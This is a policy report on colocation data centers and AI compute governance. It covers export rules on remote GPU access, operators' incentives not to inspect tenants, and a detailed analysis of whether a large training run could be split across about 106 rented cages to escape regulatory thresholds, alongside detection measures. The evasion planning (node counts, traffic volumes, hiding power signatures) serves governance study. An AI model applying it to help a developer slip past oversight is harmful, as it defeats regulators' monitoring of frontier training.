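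BIS anticipated that a customer might spread its computing over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked so that they can share resources and work as a whole. The 250 kW cage with 192 H100s described earlier comes to about 3 million TPP, and four such cages, linked, come to about 12.2 million, just over the limit. If the cages were in four operators' buildings, the tenant would know that they were linked, and the chip seller might find out by asking. Each operator would see only a quarter of the hardware, and BIS hasn't told operators to share information with one another.

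### Gaps in the rule, and doubts about it

The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States. As *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains, chips that stay in the country have not been exported, so the rule doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents them in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered some of these cases because it concerned foreign customers of US providers. Without it, an American operator must run the usual sanctions and blacklist checks on the tenant but has no comparable duty to ask about the tenant's customers.

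The rule also may not survive. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS had told companies for years that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and it had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate hadn't passed it by November 17, and it will lapse unless the Senate does so before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

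Even that bill might not add duties for landlords. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* summarizes it as covering remote access by foreign persons to controlled items. In a colocation building, the tenant provides that access by giving customers their logins. Wise nevertheless expects consequences for data center operators generally, and lawyers for large landlords will probably advise them to ask tenants more questions whether or not the bill requires it.

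BIS's claim about the 2023 control is also open to dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls its statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some data centers have unknowingly been part of export violations for three years, and WilmerHale notes that BIS wants the companies responsible to report themselves. Data centers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence for services that Chinese companies already use above the limit. BIS is taking comments until January 19, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the definitions of linked data centers and of the limit, among other points.

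### Why an operator may prefer not to know

Not knowing what tenants run has legal advantages for an operator, starting with privacy law. Equinix maintains in its contracts that it is neither a controller nor a processor of its tenants' data. If it inspected their workloads, it would see any personal data in them, such as the medical records in a hospital's database, and its position would be much harder to defend.

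Operators have a reason not to look inside their tenants' servers, because doing so could make them processors of the tenants' data. This concern has little bearing on power readings, cooling orders or the number of racks, which normally contain no information about individuals. An operator could therefore look for AI hardware in its own records without becoming a processor.

US law also gives colocation operators an advantage if they know little about their tenants' data. The CLOUD Act lets US law enforcement obtain data held by most of the giant cloud companies, even when it is stored in another country. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Key players* (2025), colocation providers "are not subject to the Cloud Act in the same way", because they do not manage or control data. For the European organizations Uptime was writing about, which worry about American access to their data, an operator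 that can't see what is on the servers is more attractive than a cloud provider. An operator that started to log its tenants' jobs would create records that an investigator could demand.

The advantage doesn't extend to records the operator already holds. Equinix collects visitors' names, employers, telephone numbers and photographs, and biometric data such as hand scans. Its privacy statement allows it to give personal data to law enforcement when the law requires it, and also when it thinks disclosure is reasonably necessary to protect public safety. So under its own statement, Equinix could tell the police who had visited a cage without waiting for a court order. Equinix's *Law Enforcement Requests* gives an email address for each region, and the company answers only requests from government-issued addresses.

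Export law also rewards ignorance, but less reliably. Whether someone needs a licence often depends on what they know, and the US definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A landlord that never learns who rents its tenant's servers faces little liability. One that investigates and finds a Chinese user may have to evict a tenant that pays millions of dollars a month, or take legal advice on whether to report it. Chip sellers now have the opposite incentive, because an unanswered question counts as knowledge. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask questions that landlords would rather be unable to answer, and BIS may have to decide how far landlords can keep avoiding the answers.

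An operator can benefit from not checking what its tenants run. YTL responded to the reports about Alibaba by saying that it sells no computing services. That describes its business, but it also works as a defense, and it wouldn't work as well for a company that had been checking its tenants' workloads and had missed one.

Operators also have commercial reasons for not looking at what tenants run. They seldom state these reasons, so they have to be inferred from what the companies promise and whom they serve. An operator such as Equinix houses companies that compete with one another, and a bank or cloud provider would not want a landlord that also houses its rivals to know which projects its servers were working on. Staying neutral is easier for an operator that doesn't have this information. The bar on competitors in CoreWeave's lease suggests the same worry.

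To see which jobs a tenant runs, an operator would need an account on the tenant's machines or monitoring equipment on the network between them. Either would give an attacker who broke into the operator a way into every tenant. Tenants with valuable models would probably insist on a promise like Switch's and Markley's not to seek digital access.

Liability also gives operators a reason not to screen. An operator that reserves the right to investigate but accepts no duty to do so, as Equinix does, can act on complaints and isn't to blame when it misses something. If it advertised that it screened for illegal training runs, a government or an injured party could ask why it had let one through. Screening would also cost money, and competitors that didn't do it could charge less.

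These are strong reasons against reading tenants' data or putting software on their machines, and customers would share most of them. They are weaker reasons against asking a tenant with several hundred accelerators to name its main customers and say whether it trains models. The tenant would answer in writing, without anybody touching a server. But the operator would lose some deniability, and it might lose the tenant to a competitor that didn't ask.

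## Could a training run be split across many colocation providers without any of them noticing?

Operators have good reasons not to look into their tenants' jobs. A developer could therefore rent space for a small share of a large training run from each of many operators, and each operator would see only one busy cage. Each would probably notice that the cage held AI hardware, unless it held only a server or two, but would be unlikely to notice that it was part of a larger run. It is less certain that a run split this way could produce a leading model, because the largest public attempt so far used only about 0.5% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53.

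### How separate sites train one model

In an ordinary run, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, they average the changes each group has calculated for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes very fast connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more as standard in modern data centers, thousands of times faster than a consumer internet connection.

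In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps between exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which dates from 2023. One round has five stages:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
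4. Each site compresses its update and sends it off.
5. The sites average all the updates, apply the average to the starting parameters, and begin the next round with identical copies again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites finish their steps with 0.90 and 0.94. Their updates (the starting value minus the final value) are 0.10 and 0.06, the average is 0.08, and both sites start the next round with 0.92. The formula for R sites is θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R)/R, where θ is the starting parameters, Δ is a site's update and α is a step size. If α is 1 and nothing is lost in compression, the new model is the plain average of the sites' models.

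Compression makes the method practical over the internet. In Covenant-72B, the largest public run of this kind, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). It used 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. At that ratio, an update for the whole model shrinks from about 290 gigabytes (GB) to about 2 GB.

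Throwing away most of an update makes it less accurate. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes the usual remedy, in which each site stores the part it didn't send and adds it to a later update, so that small changes eventually get through.

### The largest split runs so far

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The sites trained for 20 minutes, spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, and repeated the cycle, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. Rahman puts the run's total at 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

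The resulting model was respectable by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully controlled. Models from earlier split runs did much worse on MMLU. The 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

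Anyone with the right hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The organizers counted them by their blockchain identifiers and probably could not have listed which buildings housed the servers or who operated those buildings.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites train a model together without working in step. Each site sends its updates to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), using eight groups of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models matched those trained the ordinary way. The groups could run on different generations of chip. When one group failed, the others carried on, and it caught up when it returned.

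*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. It also reports a simulation of eight data centers in which the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Google organized the run itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outside colocation provider would have noticed.

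Several groups have announced larger models than Covenant-72B, but none seems to have used more computing. The clearest case is Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters but trained on only 1.1 billion tokens before the organizers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it a demonstration that the system works. It is also the public run most like the one this section asks about, because it used 48 single accelerators from multiple providers in five US data centers. Cruz doesn't say whether any of the data centers' operators knew about the run.

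The other claims are harder to assess. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1 Gbps connections, and that it was now retraining the model in public. Victor's trade newsletter, *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes connected over the internet. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter run, but the network does not appear to have completed it. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 10-billion-parameter model that the same network produced through a competition.

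*Agora* (2026) covers a different kind of run, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B over 40 days.

The table compares the runs that have published token counts. The compute figures use the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Marin's, which comes from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. Marin, an open research project that trains its model on a conventional cluster, appears for scale.

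| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites at a time | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 48 accelerators in five data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
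| Marin 535B (not split) | 11 Nvidia GB200 racks | 535 billion, of which 23 billion work on each token | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

Marin's 11 racks would draw about 1.1 MW at the 100 kW typical of such racks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives December 1 as the planned end of the main training phase, about three months after the start. In that time, one modest hall would do more than five times the computing of the largest split run.

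OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The distances between the sites are not public. Companies with their own networks of data centers coordinate their sites centrally and can pay for much faster links than the volunteers behind Covenant-72B had.

### What small sites could do, according to Rahman

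A proposed international agreement would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled a developer with a large budget who wants to avoid regulation. The model estimates how much computing the developer could get from nodes of at most that size, on ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps).

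The model takes the total computing the chips do and multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

The first term accounts for the penalty for infrequent exchange, which grows with the number of steps between exchanges, H, because copies of the model drift apart while they work alone. Rahman writes the term as 1 − α log₁₀(H), where this α is a coefficient that falls as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges waste around 9% of the computing.

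The second term is the penalty for compression. Rahman sets it at 0.99, a loss of 1%, on the strength of Covenant-72B's results.

The third term is the penalty for having many copies. Copies that train on different data can develop changes that don't combine well, and the average may be worse than either. This is usually the largest loss, and the term ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. When the model is too big for one node and is split across several, a fourth term covers the damage from compressing the data that passes between them.

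Small nodes have limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Rahman also adjusts for this by converting the result into the amount of well-planned, centralized computing that would produce an equally good model.

| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | Equivalent centralized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
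| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53 threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last row is less alarming than its first column suggests. The developer would spend $3.8 billion and pass the 10²⁶ threshold, but would get a model about as good as a well-planned run of GPT-4's size. (Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh when a model is only moderately overtrained, but this one is overtrained 51-fold.)

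The last row also needs 138 times as many nodes as the second, for ten times the computing. Rahman attributes this to efficiency falling as the number of copies grows. Slow connections probably contribute a lot too. Rahman's chip speeds imply that the 34 nodes run at about 39% of their top speed and the 4,706 nodes at under 3%, most likely because nodes that share a model spend their time waiting for data. A colocation tenant can buy a faster connection than 100 Mbps. At 1 Gbps, Rahman's model needs only 16 nodes and $13 million to reach 10²⁵.

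All these figures assume that the run can last 740 days. Rahman bases this maximum on the idea that a long run isn't worth starting if a later one with better chips, better software and more money would overtake it. The maximum is 1 divided by the sum of the three growth rates. It is about four and a half months at today's pace, but would be about two years under the proposed agreement because progress would be slow. In six months, the 34 nodes would do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the agreement's 10²⁴ limit but well short of the EU's 10²⁵.

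Rahman acknowledges that the estimates rely on extrapolation. The efficiency terms come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, while the largest configurations use up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and that every node reports on time. However, Covenant-72B did better than some of Rahman's original assumptions, and Google found that its method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. The 10²⁵ result seems plausible, since it needs about twice as many sites as Covenant-72B used. The 10²⁶ result is much more speculative.

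### A 10²⁶ run in 250 kW cages

No current law limits a colocation tenant to 16 H100s, and a developer using colocation would more likely rent a larger space. The 250 kW cage described earlier holds 192 H100s, 12 times as many as each of Rahman's nodes.

A run of 10²⁶ operations over 180 days averages 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Rahman gives an H100's top speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. If the chips average 40% of that, the run needs about 8,100 H100s. At Pilz and Heim's 10.2 kW per server, they draw about 10 MW and fill 42 cages.

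Splitting the run would waste some of this computing. Assuming it cuts efficiency to 0.4, which is close to Rahman's figures for 34 and 4,706 nodes, the run needs about 20,300 H100s, 26 MW and 106 cages. Rahman's figure for 101 nodes is 0.26, which would raise the count to about 160 cages. But a 250 kW cage has much more memory than a 16-accelerator node, so each cage could hold a larger model, and larger models lose less efficiency when many copies train separately.

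The speed of the chips matters just as much. An H100 does half as many operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more common, as it does in 8-bit. The earlier estimate of what one cage could do used figures from Heim and colleagues, who assumed an even slower rate.

| Assumed speed | H100s if not split | Power | Cages if not split | Cages at 0.4 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of top speed, 8-bit | 8,100 | 10 MW | 42 | 106 |
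| 40% of top speed, 16-bit | 16,200 | 21 MW | 85 | 211 |
| Heim and colleagues' rate | 30,000 | 38 MW | 156 | 391 |

Newer hardware would need fewer cages. By Rahman's chip figures, one of Nvidia's GB200 racks is equivalent to about 164 H100s, so 124 racks would replace the 20,300 H100s. At 100 kW each, the racks would draw about 12 MW in total and fit two to a cage, so the run would need 62 cages. But each operator would have to supply liquid cooling.

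The hardware would cost far more than the space, so a developer that can afford the chips can also afford to spread them out. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, with the same markups for servers and networking, 20,300 H100s would cost about $1 billion. Rent for 106 cages, at CBRE's average rate of $196.25 per kW a month, would be about $5.2 million a month.

### Is there enough space to rent?

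The 106 cages add up to 26.5 MW, about 18% of the 148 MW that CBRE found vacant in the eight main North American markets and about 4% of the roughly 700 MW vacant in the 16 largest markets worldwide. With the slowest chips in the table, the run would take 98 MW, or two-thirds of the North American vacancy. Total vacancy is therefore large enough, but a developer would have to compete with AI companies for it, and some of the space can't power or cool dense equipment.

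Finding enough separate operators is harder than finding enough power. Synergy Research Group tracks a little over 320 colocation companies, so placing each of the 106 cages with a different operator would involve about a third of them. Equinix alone has 268 data centers and could easily house all the cages, but it would then hold all the power readings and contracts. A tenant that placed about ten cages with each of 11 operators would be a 2.5 MW customer of each, large enough to get individual attention from sales staff and engineers.

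Rahman's small nodes have a similar problem at the top of the range. Each node is two eight-GPU H100 servers, which draw about 20 kW and fill one or two cabinets. A run on 34 nodes would need about 0.7 MW, which is easy to find, but a run on 4,706 nodes would need about 96 MW. Putting each of those 4,706 nodes in a separate building would take more than half of the 8,500 colocation sites in the highest count that Pilz and Heim found, which means many buildings would have to house several nodes.

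### What one operator would see

Rahman writes that a cluster split into nodes below the monitoring threshold "would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means". This is probably true for anyone outside the building, since a satellite or a power company can't pick out 20 kW in a data center that draws tens of megawatts. A colocation operator is much better able to notice a node, because it may have a meter on the circuit and staff who walk past the cage.

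The operator's advantage is small for a 20 kW node. Its cabinets would draw 10 to 20 kW each, at or above the top of CBRE's range for ordinary racks, but other dense computing draws as much. The operator might see "H100" on a box or a repair ticket. Otherwise, it could easily mistake the node for a busy database or a few servers rendering film.

A 250 kW cage full of accelerators, by contrast, would probably show several of the signs of AI hardware described earlier, and would be hard to mistake for an ordinary company's IT.

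Better meters could show that the hardware is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm that appears in a building's power draw when accelerators train in step. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of training runs that the server operator had declared as serving users, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, and in small-scale training it raised the computing needed by 93% to 267%.

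The result should carry over at least partly to a split run, because the accelerators inside each cage still work in step between exchanges. It is more encouraging than Alexakis and colleagues' earlier finding that a well-optimized job draws almost constant power, though both rely on simulation at the scale of whole buildings. The method needs at least two readings a second, but Equinix takes one every 15 minutes, so an operator would have to install new meters and have a reason to pay for them.

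Laboratory equipment can identify workloads better still. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, serving users and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that their classifier had not seen before. An operator would need the tenant's permission to fit such a probe inside a server.

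An operator can learn less from network traffic, even if it sells the tenant its internet connection. With Covenant-72B's method, each site uploads about 2 GB every 21 minutes and downloads about 38 GB of updates from the other 19 sites, which average 13 Mbps and 240 Mbps. Many ordinary websites and backup services move this much data. (Lidin and colleagues report that download connections did not exceed 500 Mbps, but at that speed the downloads would take ten minutes rather than 70 seconds. Presumably the real connections were faster, or the paper means megabytes per second.) With 106 sites and the same model, each site's downloads would average about 1.3 Gbps, which is more noticeable but still common for a tenant with 250 kW of servers.

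The destination of the traffic doesn't help an operator much either. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates by uploading them to and downloading them from Cloudflare, a large commercial storage service, rather than connecting to one another. An operator checking where the data went would have seen a customer using cloud storage. Rahman concludes that monitoring internet traffic favors the evader, and would have to rely on volume and routing anyway, since most traffic is encrypted.

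The pauses between rounds might show up in the power readings. If all the servers in a cage pause for 70 seconds in every 21 minutes, about one in 18 of Equinix's readings, or roughly 160 a month, would fall in a pause. A careful engineer could notice these dips, but a run on a single cluster also pauses to save its progress. Matching dips in two cities would be stronger evidence of a split run, but with Google's newer method the sites don't pause together, so even an operator hosting several of the cages might find no match.

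### Noticing the hardware and noticing the run

An operator of a 250 kW cage would therefore very likely know that it housed AI accelerators, and might suspect that they were training something. But the operator's records would contain almost no trace of the cage's connection to a hundred others. The best evidence would be in the software, which the operator has promised not to look at, or would come from comparing its readings with those of other operators, which it doesn't have.

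An operator who worked out a cage's maximum computation from its reserved power would be falsely reassured here. By the 8-bit figures above, each of the 106 cages would do only about 2.4% of 10²⁶ operations in 180 days.

A tenant with AI hardware in many cities could also have an innocent reason for it. It could be running finished models close to their users, which Thapliyal expects to be the main AI use of colocation. If an operator learned of its tenant's other sites, they would look like an ordinary service network, and in most cases they would be one.

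Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a run into smaller workloads at different cloud providers to escape government oversight. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up cash transactions so that each falls below the reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues think a cloud provider might detect a split run from how much data a customer exchanges and with which addresses, but that this would be hard unless providers shared information. Colocation operators see less than cloud providers do, so a run split across them should be even harder to detect.

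Nobody has tested whether colocation providers would notice a training run split among them. The organizers of Covenant-72B, Orion-100B and the other runs announced them publicly, and no provider appears to have been looking for them. These runs show that sites far apart can train one model together, using up to about 5 × 10²³ operations. They don't show whether operators would notice, so the argument that they wouldn't rests on what their contracts and meters leave out.

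Splitting a run also doesn't change the developer's legal duties. SB 53 and the EU AI Act count the operations used to train a model, wherever the machines are, so a developer that used 10²⁶ operations would have the same duties whether it trained the model in 106 cages or on a single campus. The landlord of a 26 MW campus would know it had a very large AI customer, while each of the 106 operators would know only that it had a sizeable one.

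## What could expose a split run that no single operator noticed?

Anyone who could put the records of all 106 operators side by side would know much more than any one of them.

| Record | What one operator has | What all the records show together |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | A company renting a 250 kW cage | One owner behind 106 cages, if it signed in its own name |
| Hardware | 24 servers with eight H100s each | 2,544 servers of the same type |
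| Dates | One move-in, one first busy day | 106 cages that became busy in the same few weeks |
| Network | Traffic to a storage service, if the operator sells the connection | Many cages exchanging data through the same accounts |
| Most computing in 180 days | 2.4% of 10²⁶ operations | About 250% of 10²⁶ operations |

The last total is far above 100% because the example assumes that splitting wastes 60% of the computing.

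A match wouldn't prove that the cages were training one model, because a network serving users would look similar. That network's cages would mostly exchange data with customers, though, and their load might follow local time. At best, the combined records would produce a short list of tenants to question. A careful developer could sign each site's contract through a different company, leaving only the hardware, dates and network traffic to compare.

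### Sharing records between providers

Researchers have mostly discussed this problem for cloud providers. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for companies that rent out computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes how their monitoring would work. Each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by hours of use) and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. It would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

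A colocation operator has no record of chip-hours, but one that meters power could estimate them. By Pilz and Heim's figures, an H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kW, so the operator would estimate about 115,000 H100-hours for the AI cage that used 146,100 kWh in a month. The true figure would be about 140,000, because the servers in that example didn't draw their full power. Guessing the wrong chip would make the error larger, but the estimate is good enough for a warning.

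The warning could still miss a split run. If it went off at 10% of 10²⁶ operations, none of the 106 cages would trigger it alone. An operator with ten of the cages would reach 24% if it added their totals together. If no operator had enough cages to reach 10%, someone would have to add up totals from different companies. Ansari points out that each provider's billing records cover only its own services, and that a customer refused by one provider can spread its computing over others or move to another country.

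Network data would be of limited help in exposing a split run. Kryś and colleagues note that the sites in the INTELLECT-1 run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could lengthen the gap to hide the pattern. They suggest that robust detection could combine know-your-customer (KYC) checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into the chips, and they cite Seferis and Fist (2025) for concrete proposals on preventing compute structuring. A colocation operator can't do much workload monitoring and doesn't control the chips, so it would mainly contribute KYC checks.

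Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could help expose a split run if they went beyond the tenant's name. Ansari describes KYC for computing as covering the customer's ultimate owners, key personnel and stated purpose. Ownership information would link several shell companies to one developer. Operators already keep lists of the people allowed into each cage, so the same engineer might turn up on lists in 15 cities. Pooling those lists would mean sharing personal data, though, and a tenant that relied on remote hands could keep its engineers off them.

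Operators would have good reasons not to share records with one another, since they compete for the same tenants and a rival would like to know who rents how much power and where. They could instead report to a government agency, as banks do under US rules on large cash transactions. The agency would look for one owner behind many cages and contact only the operators concerned. This would extend the cloud proposals to colocation operators, none of which appears to do anything like it now. Tenants would also have to trust the agency with records of where their computing is, which a cloud company planning an expansion would regard as a trade secret.

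### Following the chips

Chip sales can be traced without the colocation operator's help. The split run in the example needs about 20,300 H100s, compared with 8,100 for the same run at one site. Rahman argues that this extra hardware makes a chip registry especially effective against split training. Owners would have to report which chips they hold and when they transfer or retire them. Fist and Grunewald proposed such a registry in 2023 to enforce export controls.

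Sales records could help expose a split run without a registry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft agreement whose limit of 16 H100-equivalents Rahman modeled. Under that agreement, officials would collect several years of sales data from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server vendors such as Dell and Supermicro, then compare the sales with the clusters that owners had declared. US investigators similarly asked Nvidia for its sales records in the Megaspeed case.

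Sales records are less useful for finding smaller clusters. For a government searching its own territory, Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for clusters of 1,000 H100s and only somewhat useful for clusters of 100. A 250 kW cage holds 192 H100s, which is between the two. Smuggled chips may not appear in the records under their real owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the run in the example would need between 2% and 20% of them.

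A registry would show that a company owned 20,300 H100s, but someone would still have to locate them. Rahman describes a proposal by Brass and Aarne (2024) for chips that prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip returns an answer that only it could produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. If many chips stopped answering, that alone would alert the authorities.

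That distance is precise enough to put a chip in the Dallas area but not to say which colocation building it is in. An operator with a list of serial numbers could supply the address. The more pressing problem is that today's chips lack the location feature. Rahman says that engineers can't add it to chips without suitable firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain in use. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They think retrofitting chips with security mechanisms could take one to two years if authorities were already tracking them, but they acknowledge that owners could decline to install an update. A developer could also add older, untracked chips to a run, since low-communication training can mix hardware.

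Rahman also discusses a mechanism that would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips, and says it would directly block the exchanges between sites. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, in which sites need less than 40 Mbps. The mechanism might not block links that slow, depending on its speed threshold.

Chips that counted their own operations could measure training at any site. H100s already have performance counters, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because owners can access them through the firmware. Purpose-built counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread enough. An authority would still have to collect the counts from all the sites and add them up.

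### Payments, installers and technicians

Rahman expects large hardware purchases to be easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. Governments could audit organizations suspected of hiding purchases. The 106 cages would involve about $1 billion of hardware, and the customer would pay each colocation company about $49,000 a month in rent. A bank that saw one customer paying all 106 companies would see more of the run than any one of them.

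Big purchases of chips aren't suspicious in themselves, because cloud companies make them all the time. Small purchases are hard to find. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10²⁴ run costs $1.6 million, an amount many ordinary firms spend on servers.

Workers may be a better source of evidence than payments. Somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and Rahman argues that each of these workers is a potential whistleblower, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of sites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips and protects them from retaliation. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports the Senate has passed, would do the same for people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman wants a program on the same model for unauthorized training runs.

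Colocation weakens this argument somewhat. A tenant can order remote hands at each site, so a technician in Dallas might install 24 servers without hearing of any other cage. Only the engineers who train the model and the managers who sign the leases would know about the whole run, and there might be no more of them than for a run at a single large site. The technician might also have nothing to report, because AI servers are usually legal and seeing them in a cage isn't evidence of wrongdoing unless the tenant had to register them and didn't.

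Rahman disagrees with Scher and colleagues about where whistleblowers help most. Rahman rates them highly against private developers but low against states, because one country's program can't easily reach insiders in another country's project. Scher and colleagues consider them only somewhat useful to a government searching at home but very useful to governments checking on each other, because even a compartmentalized state project employs many people and foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about it. The agreement they propose would also offer informants asylum and safe travel, which a program run by one country may not.

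The agreement would also override any non-disclosure agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, presumably including the confidentiality clauses in colocation contracts. It explicitly protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Insiders sometimes talk without these protections, as the sources for the report on the Malaysian hard drives did.

### What an inspection could find

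Rahman thinks that physically inspecting a single node could yield evidence that exposes the rest of the operation. For example, the servers' settings must specify where to send updates, so an inspector who could read those settings would have a lead to the storage service and perhaps to the other sites. Encrypted disks would make this harder.

Inspections work best when they happen at all the sites at the same time. Rahman warns that a run using Google's Decoupled DiLoCo could survive the loss of one site. Inspecting one site first would also give the developer time to wipe the others.

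Scher and colleagues propose "challenge inspections", in which a government must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they left. A council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and inspectors could make no more than 20 a year in any one country. (As a precedent, Rahman cites the 18 nuclear inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out from 2011 to 2022.) Twenty inspections would cover less than a fifth of the 106 cages, but finding one might be enough. The limit wouldn't apply to a country's own police, who could visit as many cages as domestic law allowed.

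In a shared building, the operator would have to let inspectors in and take them to the right cage without exposing other tenants. When the FBI raided DigitalOne, it also took servers used by unrelated customers and knocked their sites offline.

### How Rahman rates the measures

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work if governments adopted them and how much they would burden people who aren't running split training. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt at evasion. The last column is an inference from what operators' contracts and records contain, not part of Rahman's ratings.

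| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? | What a colocation operator might have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No | Limit its tenants' connections |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Monitor traffic, if it sells the connection |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Confirm which chips are in which cage |
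| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Allow staff to report |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Find out the model and number of accelerators |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Open the building and cage at short notice |

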